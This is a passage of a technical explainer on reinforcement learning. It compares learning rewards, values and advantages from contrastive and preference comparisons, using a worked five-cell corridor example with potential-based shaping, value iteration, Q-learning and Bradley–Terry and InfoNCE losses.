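# Learning Rewards and Learning Values from Contrastive and Preference Comparisons

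## Rewards, returns, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. The agent, which may be a robot or a program, tries something, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward. A designer can write the reward for a board game in one line, as 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows how to write down the reward for tidying a kitchen or giving a helpful answer, so researchers have looked for ways to let the agent learn what to aim for.

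An agent can learn from comparisons. A person might watch two short clips of a robot and pick the better one. A training program might compare recordings of an expert with recordings of the agent's own attempts, or pictures of a finished job with pictures of an unfinished one. Some comparisons need no judge, as when the program compares a state that the agent reached some time after an action with a state drawn at random. Training then uses some form of *contrastive loss*, a measure of error that shrinks as the favoured example's score rises relative to the scores of the others. Most methods treat the learned score as a reward, the worth of a single step on its own. Others treat it as a value or an advantage, which already takes into account what follows the step. The distinction is easy to blur because the losses look almost alike, and stating it properly takes a few definitions.

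### The decision problem

The usual model is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes after each action, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

The *dynamics* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$. The *reward function* $r(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to that step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The rule may be random, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$. The agent can change its policy but not the dynamics or the reward function, which are part of the problem.

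As an example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. At each step it can go one cell left or right, except that going left in cell 0 leaves it there. Entering cell 4 brings a reward of 1 and ends the task. Every other step brings a reward of 0.

What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the total of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. From time $t$ onwards,

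$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 in the corridor. An agent that walks straight from cell 0 to cell 4 collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. An agent that steps right, steps back, and then walks straight to cell 4 arrives two steps later, for a return of $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$. The detour lowers the return only because of discounting. With $\gamma = 1$, every walk that reaches cell 4 would have a return of 1.

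### Values and advantages

"Value" in this literature means expected return and has nothing to do with human values. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it first takes $a$, whether or not $\pi$ would have chosen it, and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

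$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right].$$

The superscript matters because a state's value depends on the agent's policy. With the same corridor and reward, the value of cell 0 is about 0.275 for an agent that tosses a fair coin in every cell and 0.729 for one that always goes right.

Those numbers come from the *Bellman equation*, which ties the value of each state to the values of its neighbours. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the places they might lead:

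$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right].$$

There is one such equation for each state, and solving them together gives $V^\pi$.

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Several policies may be optimal at once, but they all share the same value functions, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and for these the average over actions in the Bellman equation becomes a maximum:

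$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right].$$

One can solve this by hand for the corridor, working back from the end. Cell 4 has value 0 because nothing follows it. Cell 3 has value 1 because one step right collects the reward. Each earlier step multiplies the value by the discount factor of 0.9, so cells 2, 1 and 0 have values 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.

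An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest $Q^*$ value in its current state. With only $V^*$, it would also need to know where each action leads.

Often the useful quantity is the difference between the two. The *advantage* of an action is $Q$ minus $V$, or how much better or worse it is to take that action now than to carry on with the policy. Under a poor policy an advantage can be positive. For the coin-tossing agent, cell 3 has value 0.712 and going right from there has value 1, so "right" has an advantage of 0.288. The *optimal advantage*,

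$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

is never above zero, because $V^*(s)$ is already the value of the best action. As Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, put it, the optimal advantage measures how much an action reduces the expected return relative to following an optimal policy. For the corridor:

| Cell | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ of "left" | $A^*$ of "left" | $A^*$ of "right" |
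|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | −0.0729 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.6561 | −0.1539 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0 |

In cells 1 to 3, a step left delays the reward by two steps, one out and one back, which lowers the return by 19 per cent of the cell's value. In cell 0, the agent bumps into the wall and loses only one step, which lowers the return by 10 per cent. A table of rewards for the same eight moves would contain a single 1, for going right from cell 3, and seven zeros.

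### Changing the reward without changing the task

The seven zeros slow learning, since an agent that starts out moving at random gets no sign of progress until it reaches cell 4. Designers therefore often add rewards along the way, a practice known as *reward shaping*, but these can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right. From cell 3, finishing now gives a return of 1.5. But an agent that moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever collects 0.5 on every second step, for a return of about 2.37, so the best policy is never to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes how early experimenters encountered this problem when a region gave a bonus and leaving it carried no penalty, so the agent gained reward by repeatedly returning.

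Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified the kind of bonus that is safe. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the *potential*, and add to the reward of each step the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential-based shaping*, and it leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was.

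Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a proof that takes a few lines. Add up the extra terms along any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, discounting as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs and the same power of $\gamma$, so the two terms cancel. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term for the last state goes to zero as the path grows longer. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, and does not change their ranking. This holds from any starting state, so $V$ and $Q$ both drop by $\Phi(s)$ and the advantages stay the same. Jenner and colleagues compare the potential to height in a gravitational field,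 where the energy a climb takes depends on its start and end points, not its route.

Tasks that end need one more condition, because the last term may not vanish in them. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so for any $\gamma$ above 10/99 the agent prefers the first state, which is the wrong choice. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this, and $V^*$ is already zero at cell 4.

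We can illustrate the theorem by replacing the failed bonus with one based on a potential, set to half the cell's number and to zero at cell 4. A step from cell 2 to cell 3 still earns $0.9 \times 1.5 - 1 = 0.35$, but the step back now earns −0.6. From cell 3, shuttling for ever has a return of −1.5 and finishing has a return of −0.5. The gap is 1, the same as without any bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that *individual* steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward. But the theorem rules out shaping that makes a loop worth repeating when the original task gave no reason to repeat it.

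Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a bad policy optimal. Jenner and colleagues strengthened this result for added rewards, showing that no other choice is safe even when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the remaining moves it makes.

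### Shaping with the optimal value

The theorem allows any potential, including $V^*$ itself. The shaped reward is then

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The first two terms average to $Q^*(s,a)$ over next states, so the whole expression averages to $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the optimal advantage. The corridor is deterministic, so the match is exact at every step. Going right from cell 3 gives $1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 1 = 0$, and going right from cell 1 gives $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$. Going left from cell 3 gives $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 1 = -0.19$, and bumping into the wall at cell 0 gives $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0.729 = -0.0729$. The other four moves also match the advantage table.

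The agent that stepped right, back, and then on to the end makes only one mistake under this reward, which is going left from cell 1. Because this happens one step into the walk, it lowers the agent's return by $0.9 \times 0.1539 \approx 0.139$, from the best possible 0.729 to 0.590. This loss is usually called *regret*.

A reward of this kind is unusually easy to learn from, as Knox and colleagues explain. The best action in every state now has a reward of 0 and all others have less, so the highest return from any state is 0, and accepting a lower reward now never leads to a higher return. An agent that takes the action with the highest reward at each step therefore behaves optimally, whatever the discount factor. Knox and colleagues also ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates $Q^*$ by trial and error, on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, and it learned faster with the optimal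 advantage as its reward than with the true reward. However, a designer who could write down $V^*$ would have solved the task already, so in practice people use rough stand-ins, such as the distance to the goal.

A rough potential preserves the optimal policies, but it can make the rewards of single steps very misleading. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a grid where stepping into lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step towards it earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps to zero when the episode ends. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. Only the task's own reward distinguishes the two outcomes, so the agent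 has to learn to look beyond the immediate reward. If the potential were $V^*$, the immediate reward would be enough to choose the best action.

A designer can sometimes supply the same hint either as a reward or as an initial value estimate. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given extra potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout as one without them that starts with the potential added to its estimates of $Q$. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restricts this result to the tabular case, where the learner stores a separate number for each state-action pair.

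So the same table of numbers can serve as a reward function or as an advantage function, and a method that learns scores from comparisons may learn either one. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that several earlier methods used contrastive learning to obtain reward functions. Their method obtains a value function, which they remark an agent can use directly to choose actions, unlike a reward function. In the corridor, the true reward is the same for left and right in cells 0, 1 and 2, while $Q^*$ identifies the better action in every cell. But $Q^*$ also depends on the length of the corridor, the position of the wall and the discount factor, and the reward does not. If comparisons can teach an agent either function, which one should it learn, and what does it lose by not learning the other?

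## Why a reward does not by itself choose an action

Arguments for learning values usually start from the objection that a learned reward does not by itself determine which action an agent should take.

1. A reward function scores a single step.
2. Which action is best can depend on what later steps bring.
3. To find out what they bring, an agent must know the dynamics or gather experience of them, and must then optimise over its own future choices.
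4. So a reward function does not select actions by itself.

In cell 1 of the corridor, both actions earn an immediate reward of 0, but $Q^*$ is 0.6561 for left and 0.81 for right. The difference comes entirely from a reward at least three steps away, and calculating that difference requires knowing how the cells connect.

In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) deliberately build a family of decision problems on ties like this to prove how much data learning requires. In every ordinary state, every action earns 1. The one remaining state is a dead end that earns 0 forever. The actions differ only in how likely they are to keep the agent out of it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a target accuracy of 0.1, the best action keeps the agent out with probability 0.967 and the others with probability 0.963. Always taking the best action is worth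 about 7.73, and always taking another is worth 7.5. All the problems in the family share one reward function, but no two have the same optimal policy, so an agent could know the reward perfectly and still not know which action is best.

Theorists often treat the reward as easier to learn than the transition probabilities. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, assume for much of their survey that the agent knows the reward but not the transition probabilities, since unknown rewards are comparatively simple to handle. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019), learning the reward as well adds only a lower-order term to the amount of data needed. This holds when the agent observes a numerical reward after each step, but the reward may well be harder to learn than the transition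 probabilities when it exists only in someone's judgement and the agent has to infer it from comparisons.

### From rewards to actions

An agent that knows the dynamics can use *value iteration*, which turns the Bellman equation for $V^*$ into an update rule. It starts with any guess, such as zero everywhere, and then sweeps through the states, giving each one the best available total of immediate reward and discounted next value:

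$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_k(s')\right].$$

Three sweeps of the corridor give these values:

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sweep 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's effect spreads back one cell per sweep. After one sweep, an agent in cell 1 that looks one step ahead finds 0 on both sides. After two, it finds $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ on the right and 0 on the left, so it can choose to move right. After three, it can pick the correct action in every cell, although cell 0 needs a fourth sweep to reach its true value of 0.729.

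The sweeps take a lot of computation because each one covers every state, action and possible next state. For rewards between 0 and 1, Belomestny and colleagues bound the error after $k$ sweeps by $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Getting that bound below 0.01 takes 66 sweeps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 917 when it is 0.99. The method fails when there are too many states to sweep, or when the agent stops sweeping before the reward has affected the estimated value of its current state.

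*Temporal-difference learning* replaces knowledge of the dynamics with experience. In Q-learning, its best-known form, the agent keeps an estimate of $Q^*$ and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, all estimates start at 0 and the agent repeatedly walks straight from cell 0 to cell 4. The first walk changes only the entry for going right from cell 3. The entry for going right from cell 1 stays at 0 until the third walk, when it becomes 0.81. So the reward's influence spreads back much as it does in value iteration, but the agent has to take a real step for each update.

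Errors can accumulate because each target contains another estimate, which has its own error. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that along a deterministic chain with a known final value, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of all the one-step errors from there to the end. In a 400-step task without discounting, if the one-step errors behave like independent noise with a typical size of 0.1, the value at the start is off by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$, even though the training loss, the average squared one-step error, is only 0.01. If the errors are all 0.1 and have the same sign, the value is off by 40.

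Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found signs of this at scale. They trained four standard methods on recordings of simulated robots, with up to a billion recorded steps per task. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest, which involved picking up and placing a series of cubes. Larger networks did not fix this. Targets that add up several real rewards before relying on an estimate helped a good deal. The contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues, which does not use temporal differences, did much better than the others on a long maze task. But with longer targets, every poor action in the recording lowers the estimate, so Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if that action's current estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several sampled alternatives.

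*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The agent makes many attempts and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that actions followed by high returns become more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return from the start. This requires neither the dynamics nor a value function, but it does require a lot of attempts, because each return mixes the effects of many actions. If every attempt runs out of time before reaching cell 4, all the returns are 0 and so is the estimated gradient.

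Training can also settle on a suboptimal policy. Imagine a second exit at the left end of the corridor, which the agent takes by going left from cell 0 and which gives a reward of 0.5. For an agent that goes left or right with equal probability in every cell, going left from cell 0 is worth 0.5 and going right is worth only about 0.396, because the agent then spends many steps wandering. The gradient therefore initially raises the probability of going left from cell 0, and the more often the agent does so, the less it learns about the better exit. Belomestny and colleagues note that a bonus for randomness in the policy reduces this risk. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested PPO, a popular policy gradient algorithm, on 155 benchmark tasks and found that it reached an optimal policy within five million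 steps on 95 of them.

Finally, an agent with a model of the dynamics can *search* when it has to act, by trying sequences of actions in the model. From cell 1 there are eight sequences of three actions, and only right, right, right reaches cell 4. A search that stops after two steps never gets there. The number of sequences multiplies with each further step. With 18 actions, as on a full Atari controller, there are about 3.6 trillion sequences of ten steps. Programs therefore stop early and estimate what would follow, often with a value function or by playing random moves to the end. If the model contains a mistake, search may well pick a plan that works only because of that mistake.

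### Where the argument weakens

In a one-shot decision, nothing follows the action, so $Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a)$ and the reward alone ranks the actions correctly. The same is true whenever the discount factor is 0. Much language model training is one-shot because it treats a whole answer as one action. But nobody can score every possible answer, so choosing one with a high reward still requires some optimisation.

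A reward already shaped with $V^*$ is an exception. It equals the optimal advantage, so the agent can act on it directly, and Knox and colleagues remark that running policy optimisation on it wastes computation and experience. But whoever supplied $V^*$ had to do the planning first, and the shaped reward depends on the dynamics used in that planning. If someone swapped the controls so that "left" moved the agent right and "right" moved it left, an agent following the old table of advantages by cell and action would choose the wrong move everywhere, while a reward of 1 for entering cell 4 would still describe the task.

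An agent with a perfect simulator may still lack the time to compute $Q^*$, even though the reward, the dynamics and the discount factor together determine it. The rules of backgammon are known, for example, but the game has about $10^{20}$ positions. A computer updating a million of them per second would need about three million years for one sweep of value iteration.

Sampling from the simulator avoids full sweeps, but it has a price as well. Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples an agent needs to estimate $Q^*$. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, it is about

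$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues use their dead-end problems to show that finding a near-optimal policy takes about as many. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by a thousand. At least the agent can collect the samples once and reuse them. The algorithm in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explores with no task reward at all and gathers enough data to optimise any number of reward functions later. The agent still has to do the optimisation again for each one.

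The gap also narrows when the horizon is short. In cell 3 the immediate reward picks the right action, and some tasks that look long need very little planning. Laidlaw and colleagues computed exact tables for their 155 tasks, which include Atari games and grid worlds, and calculated the $Q$ of an agent that moves at random. In 104 of the tasks, taking the action with the highest such $Q$ in each state is optimal, as it is in the original corridor. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks but only 15 of the other 51. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports a similar pattern for versions of the tasks with unreliable controls. The same rule achieves at least 95 per cent of the optimal return in more than half of those tasks, and adding a few steps of value iteration reaches that level in many more.

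This helps anyone who has to optimise a reward, but the agent still cannot act on the reward alone. The random agent's $Q$ adds up rewards to the end of the game, and estimating it takes experience of the dynamics. A designer cannot simply shorten the horizon, because counting only the next two rewards from cell 1 gives 0 for every pair of actions, so these totals cannot guide the choice. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that cutting the horizon can lose information irreversibly, however sophisticated the algorithm. Longer targets helped Park and colleagues, and they avoid the problem in this example because they end with a value estimate that covers everything after the last counted reward.

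### Is a value function enough?

The value function $V^*$ is not enough to choose an action either. The agent also needs the dynamics, to look one step ahead, and the reward, which is easier to overlook. In cell 3, going right leads to cell 4, whose value is 0, and going left leads to cell 2, whose value is 0.9. An agent that moved to the neighbour with the higher value would turn back one step from the goal. The correct choice maximises the expected value of $r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')$, which depends on the reward, the dynamics and $V^*$.

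With $Q^*$ the agent needs neither the reward nor the dynamics, but it must still find the action with the highest score. This is easy with two actions, but a robot arm with seven joints and ten settings for each has ten million, and real joints move continuously. Xu and colleagues sample candidate actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and take the best, which limits the search to actions that the model generates. Eysenbach and colleagues train a second network, called an actor, to produce actions that score highly. They write that a value function can be used directly, and they are right that no further reinforcement learning is necessary, but the actor still has to be optimised. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which turning values into a policy limited performance.

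Errors in $Q$ can also lead to a worse choice of action. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the action that looks best may be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best action, since its score may be $\varepsilon$ too high and the best action's score $\varepsilon$ too low. Repeated at every step, this loss can total $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the bound that Belomestny and colleagues give. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that is $200\varepsilon$. In the corridor, the smallest gap between the values of the two actions is 0.0729, in cell 0, so errors below 0.036 never change a decision.

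And a learned $Q$ may belong to the wrong policy. The contrastive loss of Eysenbach and colleagues estimates the $Q$ of whichever policy collected the data, which may be a mediocre one. What the agent gains by acting on it is the subject of the *policy improvement theorem*. Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ a new one that picks a definite action in each state. If

$$Q^\pi(s, \pi'(s)) \ge V^\pi(s) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

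then $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ for every $s$, and wherever the first inequality is strict, so is the second. To see why, suppose the agent follows $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ afterwards. By assumption it does at least as well as with $\pi$ throughout. The same reasoning applies at the next state, so following $\pi'$ for two steps is at least as good again, and so on until $\pi$ drops out altogether.

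Taking the action with the highest $Q^\pi$ always meets the condition, so the new policy is never worse than $\pi$, but it may not be optimal. In the corridor with the second exit, the coin-tossing agent's $Q$ is highest for left in cell 0 and for right everywhere else. Taking these actions raises the value of cell 0 from 0.448 to 0.5, but the agent could get 0.729 by going to the far end. To improve further, it has to compute $Q$ for the new policy. Under that policy, an agent that reaches cell 1 walks straight on to cell 4, so the value of going right from cell 0 rises to 0.729, and the agent chooses right there in the second round of improvement. Alternating between computing $Q$ and improving the policy is called *policy iteration*. With finitely many states and actions, it reaches an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds.

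### From $Q^*$ back to the reward

If the agent has learned $Q^*$, can it work out what the reward was? Moving one term of the Bellman equation to the other side gives

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right], \qquad V^*(s') = \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward averaged over next states. In the corridor, going right from cell 3 gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, going right from cell 1 gives $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$, and going left from cell 1 gives $0.6561 - 0.9 \times 0.729 = 0$, all as they should be. Getting from the reward to $Q^*$ took several sweeps. The way back takes one subtraction for each action in each state. With the dynamics and a discount factor below 1 held fixed, the formula also assigns a reward to any table of numbers whatever, and that table is then the $Q^*$ of that reward. Each function therefore determines the other.

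The agent needs the dynamics, or at least samples of next states, to compute the expectation, and it needs the discount factor used in $Q^*$. Using 0.95 instead of 0.9 would give going right from cell 1 a reward of −0.045, although that move carries no penalty. Precision is also a problem, because the reward is often a small difference between two large numbers. When each step gives a reward of about 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, values can approach 100, so a 1 per cent error in them is as large as the reward itself.

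The formula also depends on the level of $Q^*$, not only on the differences in value between actions. If the agent has learned the optimal advantage and uses it in place of $Q^*$, the subtracted term is zero and the formula returns the advantage itself. This advantage is the original reward shaped with $V^*$, so the agent cannot recover the original reward from it without knowing $V^*$.

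## What a comparison reveals and what it leaves open

Anyone who knows the dynamics and the discount factor can compute $Q^*$ from the reward, or the reward from $Q^*$. An agent that learns from comparisons starts with neither function. Its data show only which items came from an expert, or which of two clips a person chose. To turn such data into a score, researchers need a model of how the data arose. They mostly use one model for items from different sources and another for choices.

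### Telling two sources apart

Suppose a program receives a mixture of items, some from a distribution $p$ and some from a distribution $q$, with $\nu$ items from $q$ for each item from $p$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item $x$ came from $p$ is

$$P(p \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \nu q(x)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - \log\nu\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

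The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A logistic classifier gives each item a score $f(x)$ and uses $\sigma(f(x))$ as its estimate of this probability. Its loss is

$$L(f) = -\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\sigma(f(x))\right] - \nu\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\left(1-\sigma(f(x))\right)\right].$$

If the score can take any value for each item, we can minimise the loss one item at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p(x)\left(1-\sigma(f)\right) = \nu q(x)\,\sigma(f)$, so the best estimate is the true probability, and the best score is

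$$f^*(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - \log\nu.$$

The classifier therefore learns the logarithm of a density ratio, although nobody has modelled $p$ or $q$ separately.

In the corridor, an expert who walks straight to the exit spends a quarter of its steps in each of cells 0 to 3. The coin-tossing agent spends on average 8 steps in cell 0, 6 in cell 1, 4 in cell 2 and 2 in cell 3. With equal numbers of samples from each, the scores are:

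| Cell | Expert's share | Coin-tosser's share | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.625 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.833 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The score rises towards the exit, as $V^*$ does, but only because the coin-tosser rarely reaches the cells near it. If we compared the expert with a second expert instead, every cell would score 0.

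Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, used this fact to estimate probability distributions. They chose the noise distribution $q$ themselves, so they could add $\log q$ back to the score and recover $p$. They proved that with unlimited data the loss has no other optimum, provided the noise covers every region where the data occur. If the comparison agent never reached cell 3, the optimal score there would be infinite, so training would keep raising the score.

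With limited data, the choice of noise also affects the precision of the estimate. If the noise is too different from the data, the classifier can separate them without learning much about either. When the noise matches the data and the model is already normalised, the squared error is $1 + 1/\nu$ times the lowest attainable, where $\nu$ is the number of noise samples per real sample. The error is therefore double the minimum with equal numbers of each, and 10 per cent above it with ten noise samples per real one.

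Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced a version with many negatives, called *InfoNCE*, which they used to learn features of speech, images and text. The program receives a context $c$, such as the speech so far, and $N$ candidates for what comes later. One candidate is the true continuation, from $p(x \mid c)$, and the rest are random samples from $p(x)$. A network gives each candidate a positive score $f$, and the loss is

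$$L_N = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{f(x_+,c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j,c)}\right],$$

where $x_+$ is the true continuation. If candidate $i$ is the true one, the probability of seeing this set is $p(x_i \mid c)$ times the product of $p(x_l)$ over all the others. Dividing each such expression by the product of all the $p(x_l)$ gives

$$P(i \mid x_1,\dots,x_N,c) = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j \mid c)/p(x_j)}.$$

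The optimal $f$ is therefore proportional to the density ratio for any number of negatives. Suppose one cell comes from the expert and two come from the coin-tosser, and the three cells are 3, 1 and 0. The probability that cell 3 is the expert's is then $2.5/(2.5+0.833+0.625) \approx 0.63$.

Doubling all three ratios would leave that probability the same, so InfoNCE learns the ratio only up to a constant factor. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that InfoNCE's scores therefore cannot be used in a formula that needs the ratio itself. The factor can also differ between contexts, because the loss never compares candidates across them. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this can distort the ranking of actions when the context includes an action. The two-class loss does not have this problem, since $\nu$ fixes the level of its score.

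### Turning choices into differences in score

The usual model of choices goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, every item has a score $u$, and a person picks $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}} = \sigma\left(u(A)-u(B)\right).$$

Solving for the scores gives

$$u(A)-u(B) = \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)}.$$

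If someone picks $A$ over $B$ 73 per cent of the time, the difference in reward is about 1. If they also pick $B$ over $C$ 73 per cent of the time, the model predicts that they will pick $A$ over $C$ 88 per cent of the time. People may not choose this way, so the model is a testable assumption.

When the items are clips of behaviour, $u$ is usually the sum of the rewards in the clip, sometimes divided by a temperature that sets how random the choices are. Training minimises $-\log\sigma\left(u(\text{chosen})-u(\text{rejected})\right)$ over the recorded choices.

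### The same loss on different data

With two candidates and $f = e^g$, the InfoNCE loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{g(x_+)}}{e^{g(x_+)}+e^{g(x_-)}} = -\log\sigma\left(g(x_+)-g(x_-)\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $g$ in place of $u$, so the same code can train both. In InfoNCE, an item is the positive example because of where it came from, whereas in preference learning it is positive because a person chose it.

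A contrastive score depends on how common an item is in $p$ relative to $q$, so if the item becomes ten times as common in $p$ but not in $q$, its score rises by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Showing a judge the same pair of clips ten times as often makes the estimated difference in their rewards more precise, but does not change the true difference under the Bradley–Terry model.

Breaking up the pairs also changes the learned scores. Suppose a judge prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ 95 per cent of the time, a score difference of 3. A researcher makes pairs at random from equal numbers of copies of $A$ and $B$, so half the pairs contain two identical clips. Clip $A$ then makes up 73 per cent of the winners and 27 per cent of the losers. A classifier trained to tell winners from losers one clip at a time learns a difference of only 1.95. It still ranks $A$ above $B$, but the score difference no longer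 matches the strength of the judge's preference.

Preference learning can nonetheless take the exact form of a well-known contrastive method, as Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, showed. The method is SimCLR, which learns features of images by making an anchor more similar to a positive example than to negative ones. Their agent first learns a feature vector $B(s,a)$ from recordings that contain no rewards. The match then needs two assumptions:

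- The reward is a weighted sum of these features.
- The features are orthonormal over the recordings, meaning that the average product of two different features is 0 and the average square of each is 1.

If the temperature equals the length of the clip, the preference loss becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot \bar B(\sigma^+)}}{e^{z\cdot \bar B(\sigma^+)}+e^{z\cdot \bar B(\sigma^-)}},$$

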